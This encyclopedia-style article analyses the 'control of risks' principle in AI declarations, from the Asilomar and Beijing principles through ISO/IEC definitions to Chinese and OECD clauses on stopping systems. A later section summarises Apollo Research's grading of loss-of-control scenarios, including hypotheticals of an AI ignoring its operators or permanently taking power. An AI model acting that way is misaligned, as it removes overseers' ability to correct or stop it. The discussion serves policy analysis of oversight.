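# Control of risks as a principle in national and industry declarations on AI

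## What the principle says and where it comes from

Control of risks is a recurring principle in public declarations on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and expert groups that adopt it promise, in varying words, that AI systems will be safe, secure, reliable and under human control. The promise is usually a sentence or two in a longer list that also covers fairness, privacy and shared benefit.

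Two early texts, neither of them law, show the principle in its two basic forms. The Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers agreed on at a conference in California in January 2017, call for AI systems to be safe and secure for as long as they run. The Beijing AI Principles, which Chinese institutes and universities released on 25 May 2019, include a clause headed "Control Risks".

### The Beijing clause

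The clause is a single sentence in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng et al., 2019). It calls for "continuous efforts" to improve the maturity of AI systems (how far experience has proven the technology in the conditions where people will use it), their robustness (whether they cope with unusual or hostile inputs), their reliability (whether they do their job consistently) and their controllability (whether people can observe, correct and stop them). The stated purpose is to protect the data, the AI system itself, and the environment in which the system operates. In a hospital that uses AI to sort incoming patients, these would be the patient records, the software, and the patients and staff who depend on it.

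The two halves of the sentence don't match as closely as its wording suggests. The hospital's system could score well on all four properties while a thief copies patient records from a badly guarded server, because none of the properties covers secrecy. Anyone using the clause as a checklist should probably check all seven items rather than just the four properties.

The principle is the fourth of seven for research and development, which are followed by three for users and five for governance. Its place in the first group puts the duty on the people who build AI systems, although its wording names nobody. A neighbouring principle, "Be Responsible", explicitly asks researchers and developers to take "concrete actions" to reduce the risks of their products. In the governance part, the drafters call for more detailed guidelines for particular fields, and for implementation through "the whole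 life cycle of AI research, development, and application". They seem to have expected others to fill in the detail. They also wanted the principles to change as AI develops.

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led the release. Zeng ran BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and safety, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local*. BAAI is itself a creation of local government: as ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) explains, Beijing's science and technology commission and the government of the city's Haidian district set it up, with support from the national science ministry. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the principles on the day of release. The alliance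 involved firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), which is a looser tie than a signature from each firm. (Some later reprints date the release to 28 May. Xinhua carried the news on the 26th, so they are wrong.)

The text therefore has official origins but is not a government document. Zeng also belonged to the national expert committee that published its own governance principles in June 2019, as the member list in New America's *Translation* shows.

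### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the 2017 conference and publishes the resulting 23 principles. Under the sixth of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their "operational lifetime", and "verifiably so where ...". The qualifier applies only to "verifiably so". Read strictly, the principle therefore requires every system to be safe, even one whose safety nobody can check.

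Four more of the principles bear on control of risks:

- *Failure transparency* (7): if an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why.
- *Value alignment* (10): designers should build highly autonomous systems so that there is assurance that their goals and behaviour match human values throughout their operation.
- *Human control* (16): people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems.
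- *Recursive self-improvement* (22): systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures", of a kind that the principle leaves open.

Human control in this sense covers only the decision to hand over a task. A person can make that decision freely and then be unable to stop the system. The Beijing AI Principles use the word "controllability", which comes closer to covering the ability to stop it.

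The organisers started from published reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They condensed the list into a draft, surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups reviewed the wording and proposed some new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then asked all attendees which versions they supported. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

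That high bar probably favours wording that few people object to, and clearing it is little evidence that the supporters meant the same thing. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed, told the institute that he agreed with principle 19, which warns against assuming upper limits on AI capabilities, but that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. The organisers claimed only that the list would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals", in a post reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

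The word "verifiably" in principle 6 caused the most difficulty. Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked several researchers what they took the principle to mean. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, said that verification may be impossible if it means mathematical proof, and may not be good enough if it means taking the steps that make a good outcome most likely, when the small remaining risk is a catastrophe. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that formal verification, in which engineers prove that a system will satisfy stated constraints, could scale up to learned behaviour. She also pointed out that it is easy to leave an important constraint off the list. John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE was more hopeful. He argued that two people who disagree about what "safe" means can still go through the same checklist together, and one can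 ask the other why items 11 to 15 are missing. A checklist does make such disagreements visible, but principle 6 does not assign anyone to write it.

### Effort and result

The Beijing AI Principles call for continuous effort, while the Asilomar AI Principles call for a condition that a system either meets or doesn't, with evidence where feasible. Ordinary contracts contain the same distinction, since a doctor owes the patient diligent treatment, while a courier owes the customer a delivered parcel.

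Both wordings have a loophole. A developer who cuts a system's failure rate from one in ten to one in eleven has satisfied the Beijing wording, even though the system may still be unfit for use. Under the Asilomar wording, effort is not enough, but a developer can argue that verifying this kind of system is not feasible. The Beijing wording does suit a technology that keeps changing, because no certificate ever ends the developer's duty, and the Asilomar wording gives auditors a yes-or-no question to answer.

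Neither text sets a threshold for reliability, specifies a test, or makes anyone responsible for approving a system. Principle 9 of the Asilomar list calls designers and builders "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems, which is much weaker than making one of them answerable for a failure. The Beijing text leaves all four of its properties undefined, and Chinese usage in this area has been slow to settle. As late as December 2025, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reported no established definition of "loss of control" over AI in the Chinese literature. Its author, Li Qiang, proposed defining the term as either a system's failure to operate in line with the objectives people intended or people's inability to effectively oversee it and intervene.

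### California's resolutions and soft law

In 2018 both houses of the California legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, with no votes against it. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) records that the Secretary of State entered it in the statutes on 7 September 2018. In June 2023 Assembly Member Hoover introduced ACR 96, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) describes as "virtually identical" to the earlier resolution. The text of ACR 96, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), states that 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed the principles by then.

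ACR 96 did not pass. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023, the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee nine days later, and nothing further happened. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the resolution's legislative history records no enactment.

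The operative sentence of ACR 96 records the Legislature's support for the principles "as guiding values" and does not require developers to do anything differently. After the 2018 vote, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

Texts of this kind are usually called soft law. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce. It includes principles, private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programmes. Hard law means legislation and regulation. A legislature can produce either. California's produced soft law here, because endorsement by elected politicians does not turn a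 text into hard law.

*Soft law 2.0*, a paper from an Arizona State University programme, counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019, only 20 of which appeared between 2001 and 2014. Principles made up 158 of the total. Governments had initiated roughly a third of all programmes, so soft law is not confined to companies that want to regulate themselves. Soft law is attractive because it is flexible. Any organisation can start or amend a programme, and the text can cross borders where legislation cannot. However, compliance depends on incentives, such as reputation, access to insurance or grants, or the wish to head off stricter rules, and a bare list of principles supplies none of these.

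Soft law can later become binding. The European Union's AI Act has requirements on transparency and accountability that come in part from ethics guidelines an EU expert group drew up in 2019, as BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* points out. The exact wording of a declaration matters partly because a vague phrase may later end up in a statute.

### The lifecycle

An AI system's lifecycle runs from design and training through testing, release and operation to retirement. In the Asilomar AI Principles, "operational lifetime" most naturally means the time the system is in use, which excludes training and testing. The Beijing AI Principles also cover research and development, but they do so in the governance part and for the principles as a whole. Neither document mentions retirement.

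The stages matter because a fault can enter at one and surface at another. An engineer who trains a system on skewed data introduces a fault long before any user sees it. A system that keeps learning after release can also drift from the behaviour its testers approved. Conn recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up bad behaviour from its surroundings and produced results quite the opposite of what its makers intended. The philosopher Susan Schneider raised a harder case with her, a future system that could rewrite its own code. A certificate issued at release would not cover the rewritten program.

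### Safety and security

Both founding texts contain the words "safety" and "security" or their adjectives, which are easy to confuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent: safety is about avoiding unintended harm, and security is about withstanding deliberate attack. They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number that she computes from the message. Bob repeats the computation, and a mismatch reveals the damage. But the checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key which only she and Bob hold.

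A system can be safe without being secure, or the reverse. A self-driving car may drive well in normal traffic and still be open to remote hacking, and a medical system may keep its data secure and still give biased advice. A failure of one can also lead to a failure of the other. An attacker who takes over the car can crash it, and an adversary can exploit a predictable bias for targeted disinformation. Sometimes improving one may weaken the other, since openness about how a model works helps engineers find faults but may also help attackers. Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, told Conn that security can also support safety. If even a malicious attacker cannot push a system into some unwanted action, he said, the system is less likely to take that action by itself.

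Sources disagree on whether misuse is a matter of safety or security. Lin and colleagues classify tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code as a security problem, but they note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 classifies malicious use as a safety problem. The wider sense of safety works better for reading declarations. In this sense, safety is the absence of unacceptable harm caused by the system, whether or not anyone intends it, and security is the protection of the system and its data against deliberate attack, theft or tampering. The definition matters for the Beijing clause because its drafters ask for security for the data, both safety and security for the system itself, and only safety for the surroundings. The clause therefore covers a fraudster who uses a working system against the public only if safety is defined in the wider sense.

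Translation makes this harder, because the Chinese term 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security". When Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全 in December 2024, the English version used "AI safety and security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the term is also political in practice, since a Chinese AI safety standard from March 2025 puts violations of "core socialist values" first in its list of 31 main risks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom the article cites and partly disputes, argues that official usage has begun to include the existential risks that worry researchers abroad. Both can be true, and a standard from 2025 is weak evidence of what Zeng's group meant in 2019. For readers of a Chinese declaration in English translation, it is safer to put little weight on whether it says "safety" or "security" and to look at what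 the drafters want protected.

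## What maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability each require

The Beijing AI Principles do not define maturity, robustness, reliability or controllability, but technical standards define all four. Anyone who has to test whether a commitment has been met can use those definitions, with some care, because they sometimes differ between standards.

Most of the relevant standards come from two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish their computing standards jointly. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) sets out the field's general vocabulary. *Product quality model* (ISO/IEC 25010, 2023) covers all software and IT products, and *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) adapts an older edition of it to AI. *Controllability of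 automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) covers only controllability. These standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. The vocabulary predates ChatGPT, and a draft amendment to it on generative AI (ISO/IEC, 2025) is listed for publication in March 2027.

The table below applies the definitions to the hospital program that sorts incoming patients. Its wording for 25010 comes from the Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product quality model* (2024).

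| Property | Everyday sense | Technical wording | Standard | What would count as failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Past its teething troubles | "perform specified functions without fault under normal operation" | 25010, Bureau of Indian Standards edition, under the name "faultlessness" | The program crashes on routine cases on an ordinary day |
| Robustness | Sturdy, hard to upset | "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances" | ISO/IEC 25059 | Accuracy collapses when a nurse misspells a drug name |
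| Reliability | You can count on it | "perform specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time" | 25010, Bureau of Indian Standards edition | In one month it sends more urgent patients to the slow queue than the hospital agreed to accept |
| Controllability | Someone can step in | Lets a controller "intervene in the functioning of the AI system" | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | A nurse presses stop and the program goes on reordering the queue |

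### Reliability

The technical definition of reliability requires specifying which functions a system must perform, under which conditions, and for how long. A company that promises "reliable AI" has specified none of these. The same three elements appear in ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that change after release. *Update Opacity* also credits a looser definition to NIST, the American standards institute behind the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which is continued correct operation under expected conditions and over time. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, is looser still. It defines the term as "consistent intended behaviour and results", with no conditions or period, so nobody could say on a given day that a system had failed to meet it. The word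 "intended" still matters, because a program that gives every patient with chest pain the same wrong priority is consistent but not reliable.

People who build these systems use the words more loosely. Practitioners who answered questions for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) tended to name robustness, repeatability and reliability together, and one described robustness as the result of reliability and consistency. This is fine in conversation, but in a contract it would leave the parties arguing over which test the supplier had failed.

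Even the careful definition of reliability covers several properties a buyer might want. Besides faultlessness, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of 25010 includes availability (the system is up when someone needs it), fault tolerance (it works despite hardware or software faults) and recoverability (it comes back after a failure). A program that fails for one second every day is up 99.999% of the time, while one that fails once a year for two weeks is up 96% of the time. Most hospitals would prefer the first program, even though it fails far more often.

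To put a number on reliability, engineers treat it as a probability: the chance that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of tasks. The simplest model assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate λ (lambda). In any short interval dt, a system that is still working has a chance λdt of failing, so the probability R of having survived so far shrinks at the rate dR/dt = −λR. Since R is 1 at the start, the solution is

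R(t) = exp(−λt).

At a failure rate of λ = 0.001 per hour, a system fails once per thousand hours on average. Its chance of running without a failure is about 90% over 100 hours and about 37% over 1,000 hours, so it will probably fail at least once in the first thousand hours.

Engineers can also measure use instead of time. A railway standard in the database of ERA, the European Union's rail agency, allows cycles, running hours or kilometres. For AI the natural unit is usually the task. If each task has an independent chance p of failing, the chance that n tasks in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent is an AI system that carries out a job in several steps with little human approval along the way. By this formula, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a hundred-step job without an error about 37% of the time.

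### Why a constant failure rate suits AI poorly

A constant failure rate describes parts that break at random reasonably well. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from faults in the requirements, design or implementation, or from changes in context. A fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so the failure rate λ depends on the inputs as much as on the program.

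Suppose that half of all hospitals never send the program an input that triggers the fault, while the other half send one at a rate of 0.002 per hour. The average rate is 0.001 per hour, so the formula gives every hospital a 37% chance of running the program for a thousand hours without a failure. The actual chance is 100% for the first half and 14% for the second.

The failure rate can also change over time, in which case the formula becomes R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u)du), where λ(u) is the rate at time u. If the developer ships an update after 500 hours that raises the rate from 0.001 to 0.004 per hour, the chance of running 1,000 hours without failure drops from 37% to 8%. The formula is correct but not much help in advance, because nobody knows the failure rate of an unwritten update. Systems that keep learning in operation, which ISO/IEC 22989 calls "continuous learning", change even without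 an update. *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, warns that this undermines earlier testing.

A thousand copies of one model can also all fail on the same input on the same morning, whereas a thousand pumps will mostly break down on different days. A city that buys the same program for every hospital can't count on the other hospitals to take patients when one hospital's system fails.

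And someone has to decide what a failure is. ISO/IEC 25059 acknowledges that machine-learning systems usually have a certain expected error rate, so a promise of operation "without failures" needs a threshold, such as any patient placed two or more levels too low. A reliability figure for an AI system is therefore a fact about one version, used on one mix of inputs, with one definition of failure. (How many trials it takes to estimate the figure is a separate matter.)

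### Two meanings of maturity

In software engineering, maturity used to be a part of reliability and meant, roughly, that a product was reliable enough in normal use. The second edition of ISO/IEC 25010, published in November 2023, replaced "maturity" with "faultlessness", according to ISO/IEC's list of changes. The AI quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, came out five months earlier and cites the 2011 edition of 25010 by date, which under ISO's rules refers to that edition only. So 25059 still uses "maturity" for what looks like much the same property that the current 25010 calls "faultlessness".

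Outside software quality, maturity usually means technology readiness, or how well proven a technology is in real use. The best-known measure is the nine-level readiness scale that began at NASA, which runs from basic principles on paper to a system that has worked in real operation. The Bureau of Indian Standards text on functional safety also has a separate clause on the maturity of the technology among its risk factors.

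A product can be mature in one of the two senses and not the other. Spam filtering is a mature technology, but a particular spam filter can still be full of bugs. A new kind of diagnostic program might run without a fault in its first week yet have almost no track record. Readiness for one setting also doesn't guarantee readiness for another. A program that radiologists have used on adult X-rays for ten years is close to unproven in a children's hospital.

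The Beijing clause lists reliability separately, which suggests that its drafters used "maturity" to mean technology readiness rather than one part of reliability. This is only weak evidence, since drafters often pile up near-synonyms. Readiness is also the more useful reading for control of risks, because it covers something the other three properties leave out, which is whether anyone has used this kind of system in this kind of place before. In this sense, a system fails on maturity if its developer has no record from conditions like the ones it is about to enter.

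### Robustness

Read literally, "under any circumstances" is a requirement that every system fails, since a flood in the server room is a circumstance. ISO/IEC 25059 gives examples, among them unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs and external interference, but it sets no limit. To get something testable, the drafter has to name the disturbances and the loss of accuracy that is tolerable. If A is the program's accuracy on ordinary inputs and A_d is its accuracy under disturbance d, the requirement becomes

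A − A_d ≤ δ for every disturbance d on the list.

If A is 95% and δ is three percentage points, a program passes that item if it drops to 93% on misspelled notes and fails if it drops to 80%.

Robustness in this sense means that a program's accuracy stays the same across conditions, even if it is low. A program that is right 60% of the time in all conditions is therefore as robust as a program can be, so a usable requirement also needs a minimum value for A_d.

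The examples in 25059 mix accidents with attacks, which call for different tests. Testing a program only on smudged scans shows very little about how it handles scans that someone has deliberately altered pixel by pixel.

How robustness relates to reliability is surprisingly unsettled. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) draws the line where most people would: reliability is consistent performance under known, standard conditions, and robustness is normal functioning under a broad range of conditions, including unexpected ones. The official texts put one inside the other instead, and they do it in opposite directions. In 25059, robustness is a part of reliability. In ISO/IEC's 2020 report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, and in a draft of 22989, reliability is a part of robustness, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found on comparing them. The survey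 concluded that the relationship is "still not fully understood". (The final text of 25059 manages to do both, since reliability also turns up among the conditions that robustness covers.)

This matters when a declaration uses only one of the words, because a signatory who promises reliability also promises robustness under ISO/IEC 25059's definition, but promises less under TR 24028's. The Beijing clause avoids this ambiguity by naming both. However, it may require too much. ISO/IEC 25059 mentions a possible trade-off between robustness, correctness and efficiency, so a developer required to keep improving everything could make a system more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary patients.

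### Controllability

Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it represents its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. For example, a triage program is not controllable if it lacks either a display of what it is doing or a working stop button.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 sets no deadline for control. Its introduction says only that a handover of control ideally takes place within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, is stricter. It distinguishes "user controllability", where a user can intervene appropriately and in a timely manner, from "intervenability", where an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. Suppose a stop command takes ten minutes to reach a program that reorders the queue every second. The program arguably satisfies both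 conditions of TS 8200, but it fails the timing test in 25059. Only the stricter version is useful for control of risks, so controllability here means the degree to which a person or another system can observe, correct, stop or take over an AI system *in time to matter*.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", so a system controlled only by another program could qualify as controllable. A commitment to *human* control in a declaration is therefore stricter than the standard, and an auditor who relies on a TS 8200 assessment should check who or what the controller was.

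"Control" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Engineers control a machine by comparing its output with the expected output and correcting the difference, while managers control a risk by repeatedly assessing and reducing it. TS 8200 covers the engineering meaning and expressly excludes the other. The Beijing clause uses both, the management meaning in its heading, "Control Risks", and the engineering meaning in the word "controllability". A company can control risks in the management sense, by keeping a thorough risk register and reviewing it every month, and still have no means of stopping the system.

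ISO/IEC 22989 also defines "autonomous" more narrowly than advertisers do. An autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight, so autonomy in this sense is close to the opposite of controllability. The standard calls a system "automated" if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. A car that drives itself to the address its passenger chose is automated by this definition, not autonomous.

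### How the properties come apart

A system can be reliable without being controllable. For example, a program might run a town's water pumps on schedule for six years without a failure, during which time the contractor who held the only stop password goes out of business. If a water main then bursts, the program will keep pumping as specified, and nobody will be able to stop it.

A translation tool that shows the user each sentence and waits for approval is about as controllable as software can be, but it may still get every third sentence wrong. Safety then depends entirely on the user, who has to keep catching mistakes even when tired.

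Drafters should worry most about a robust system with the wrong goal. Suppose a video site builds a recommender to maximise minutes watched. The system copes with new users, garbled data and attempts to game it, so it keeps recommending clips to a sleepless teenager under all these conditions. A less robust system would do less harm. Maturity doesn't solve the problem either, since recommenders are a mature technology. None of the four properties includes a check on whether the goal is a good one, and defining reliability in terms of "specified functions" leaves that judgement to whoever wrote the specification. The Asilomar list covers it in a separate principle, value alignment.

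### Degrees of lost control

Under TS 8200, the water company's system is in an "out of control state", which means that it is in an unsafe state and cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The cause can be as ordinary as an interrupted connection or a shortage of resources. The definition covers only whether instructions can get through and take effect, so it applies however serious the consequences are.

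For policy the size of the harm obviously matters. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that existing definitions of loss of control varied widely, from any lapse in reliable oversight to situations with no path back. For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), its researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They proposed three grades:

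- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but stays below the economic threshold that the American government uses for national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering, and containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible: humanity becomes extinct.

The burst main would be a Deviation, the lowest severity grade. A chatbot that ignored its operators for a week but did little in that time would probably be one too. Because the scale measures damage rather than failure of control, a signatory could completely break a promise of controllability and the incident could still receive the lowest grade.

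The boundaries between grades have two problems. An AI system that permanently took power from people without killing them would be too permanent for the Bounded grade and not severe enough for the Strict one. The lower threshold is also set relative to the United States, and an event that the United States could absorb could ruin a small country. Apollo Research describes the scale as approximate, which is reasonable for a vocabulary, but anyone who copied it into a treaty would need to fix both problems. The main recommendation, that different grades call for different legal duties, still seems right, because treating them alike leads governments to overreact to small failures and underprepare for large ones.

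Apollo Research also describes a "state of vulnerability" that precedes any loss-of-control event. In this state, at least one highly advanced system has, or could get, enough capabilities, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a Bounded or Strict loss of control. This state is closer to what a controllability promise covers than the three grades are, because a signatory can break such a promise long before anything goes wrong.

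### The Chinese terms

Three Chinese expressions cause most of the translation problems. *Anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, as the previous section explained. *Kekong* (可控) means controllable, and *kekongxing* (可控性) means controllability. *Zizhu kekong* (自主可控) refers to technology under domestic control, which foreign suppliers cannot cut off, though it looks like a stronger form of *kekong*.

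The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes it hard to translate in the governance principles that China's national expert committee published in June 2019. The English version on the site of Stanford's DigiChina project has "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" in the preamble and "Secure/safe and controllable" in the heading of the fifth principle. Under that heading, the committee calls in one sentence for attention to the "safety/security" of AI systems and for "AI security assessment". The Chinese text uses *anquan* each time. An English reader who saw only "AI security assessment" would expect an audit of passwords, stolen data and tampering, but the committee's phrase also covers what the reader would expect from an "AI safety assessment", such as checking whether the system gives dangerous medical advice. The Chinese title of the country's AI Safety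 Governance Framework also uses *anquan*.

*Zizhu kekong* leads to larger translation errors. *Zizhu* means self-determining or independent, and it is also the word for "autonomous" in the Chinese term for autonomous weapons. A translator unfamiliar with industrial policy could therefore render 自主可控的人工智能系统 as "autonomous and controllable AI systems", which sounds like a promise that machines will act on their own and still obey people. The phrase normally means something like "AI systems under independent domestic control", referring to control over chips, software and supply chains. Under the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy, "autonomous and controllable" is close to a contradiction, so its appearance in an English text suggests a mistranslation.

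A model can have either property without the other. If it runs on Chinese chips and software but its operators cannot stop it, it is *zizhu kekong* but not *kekong*. The reverse is true of a model that runs on imported chips and has a working stop command. Someone who confuses the two terms when comparing declarations will either credit a government with a safety promise it never made or dismiss a real promise about human control as trade policy. The control is usually over supply if the text is about chips, operating systems or supply chains, and over the machine if it is about the behaviour of AI systems.

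## What governments and international bodies have promised

Governments have included clauses on controlling risks in declarations on AI since at least 2017. The clauses are worded similarly because their drafters reuse the same few adjectives. The clauses differ more in whether they require anyone to check a system and whether they allow anyone to stop it.

### The first official clauses

Japan produced one of the earliest declarations on AI. On 28 July 2017, the Conference toward AI Network Society, a panel advising Japan's communications ministry, released nine principles for AI research and development in its *Draft AI R&D GUIDELINES for International Discussions* (2017). Japan prepared the text for talks in the G7 group of large economies and in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, according to *AI R&D GUIDELINES*,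 an entry in the OECD's policy database.

The Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report* shows that the Japanese list has a principle of controllability separate from those on safety and security. A developer's good accident record therefore doesn't answer the question of whether its system can be stopped. The duty is mild, since developers only have to pay attention to controllability. In their comments, the experts encourage developers to test systems in a closed setting first and to consider whether shutdown, disconnection and repair would work. Like the ISO/IEC controllability standard, the comments leave a gap by accepting supervision by other trustworthy AI systems as well as by people.

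China's national expert committee on AI governance, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, published eight principles on 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing AI Principles. The fifth covers safety and controllability. In its official English text, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says developers should continuously improve transparency, interpretability, reliability and controllability, so that systems become easier to trace, audit and monitor. They should also improve robustness and resistance to interference. The principle omits maturity, which the Beijing clause includes. The committee wanted China to develop the capacity to assess AI safety but didn't say who would do the assessing. The eighth principle applies all of this to the whole lifecycle of products and services.

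The official English version is stronger than the Chinese in one place. It says AI safety "should be ensured", while an independent translation, DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), says only to "pay close attention" to safety. DigiChina is closer to the Chinese verb, 关注 (*guanzhu*), which means to pay attention. A foreign government that quotes the official English to Beijing is therefore asking it to ensure safety, when the committee promised only to pay attention to it.

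Two Western texts came out on 8 April and 22 May 2019, according to *Comparison of AI guidelines* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the first. Its requirement of "technical robustness and safety" includes resilience to attack, accuracy, reliability, reproducible results and a fallback plan, under which a system that runs into trouble might switch to simpler rules or ask a human operator before it continues. The group covered human control in a separate requirement, "human agency and oversight", so comparing only the technical requirement with China's fifth principle would miss it.

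The second was the OECD's recommendation on AI. Under its principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, so that they work appropriately and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. This is better drafted than most of its rivals because it lists kinds of conditions to test against, though "unreasonable" leaves the threshold open. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, so China has accepted this wording too.

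### The right to stop a system

A developer can build a controllable system and leave open who may use the controls. The Chinese committee addressed this on 25 September 2021, when it issued a longer set of rules. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an unofficial translation, has four entitlements for people in article 3:

- full power to make decisions
- a choice whether to accept a service that AI provides
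- the right to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time
- the right to suspend the operation of an AI system at any time

No other declaration discussed here goes as far, but it is unclear who holds the last right, to suspend a system, because the norms give it to "humans". At the hospital with the triage program, a patient could clearly refuse to let it sort her. Read literally, the norms would also let her suspend it for everyone else in the waiting room, which can hardly have been the intent. Later articles suggest a more workable division. Article 16 requires suppliers to give users a simple way to leave the AI mode. Article 17 requires suppliers to monitor their systems and be ready to help "relevant entities" intervene in accordance with the law. This probably means that a user can leave the system and that the operator or a public authority can stop it.

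*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives people a right to "terminate" a system's operation, while the AGORA translation has "suspend". If people may only suspend a system, they will next argue about who may restart it.

The norms also set separate duties for each kind of actor. Managers, including those who make policy and supervise, must monitor risks and set up early warnings (article 8). Developers must "gradually realize" systems that others can verify, audit and supervise (article 12), which is again a promise of effort. Suppliers must not sell products that fall short of quality standards (article 15). This is the firmest rule in the text, but the committee didn't specify the standards.

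Article 25 puts the norms into effect from the day of publication, although AGORA lists them as proposed. CSET points out that they contain no penalties or means of enforcement, so they are soft law already in force.

Two months later, in November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. (The United States was not a member at the time.) UNESCO asks everyone involved to avoid and address both unwanted harm and vulnerability to attack throughout the lifecycle, which it defines as running from research to the dismantling of the system. It is also stricter than most about what people may delegate to AI. They may rely on AI for efficiency, but they keep ultimate responsibility and should not cede decisions about life and death. This limits delegation in advance, whereas the right in China's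 norms matters once a system is running.

The OECD added its own clause in May 2024. It calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, so that people can have a system "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" if it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The word "safely" matters because abruptly switching off a program that balances a power grid could cause the harm that the clause is meant to prevent. The clause requires a working way to stop a system but doesn't specify who should use it. China's norms do give people permission to stop a system, though they are less explicit about whether the means of stopping it has to work. The G20's endorsement dates from 2019, so it doesn't cover the OECD's new clause.

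### Declarations after ChatGPT

Three international texts appeared within about two weeks in the autumn of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. President Xi Jinping announced the first at a forum in Beijing on 17 and 18 October. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on research and development entities to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Taken literally, this promises a result for every system at all times, and a developer would break the promise if a connection dropped for even a minute. The initiative also calls for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, and for technology that people can review, monitor and trace.

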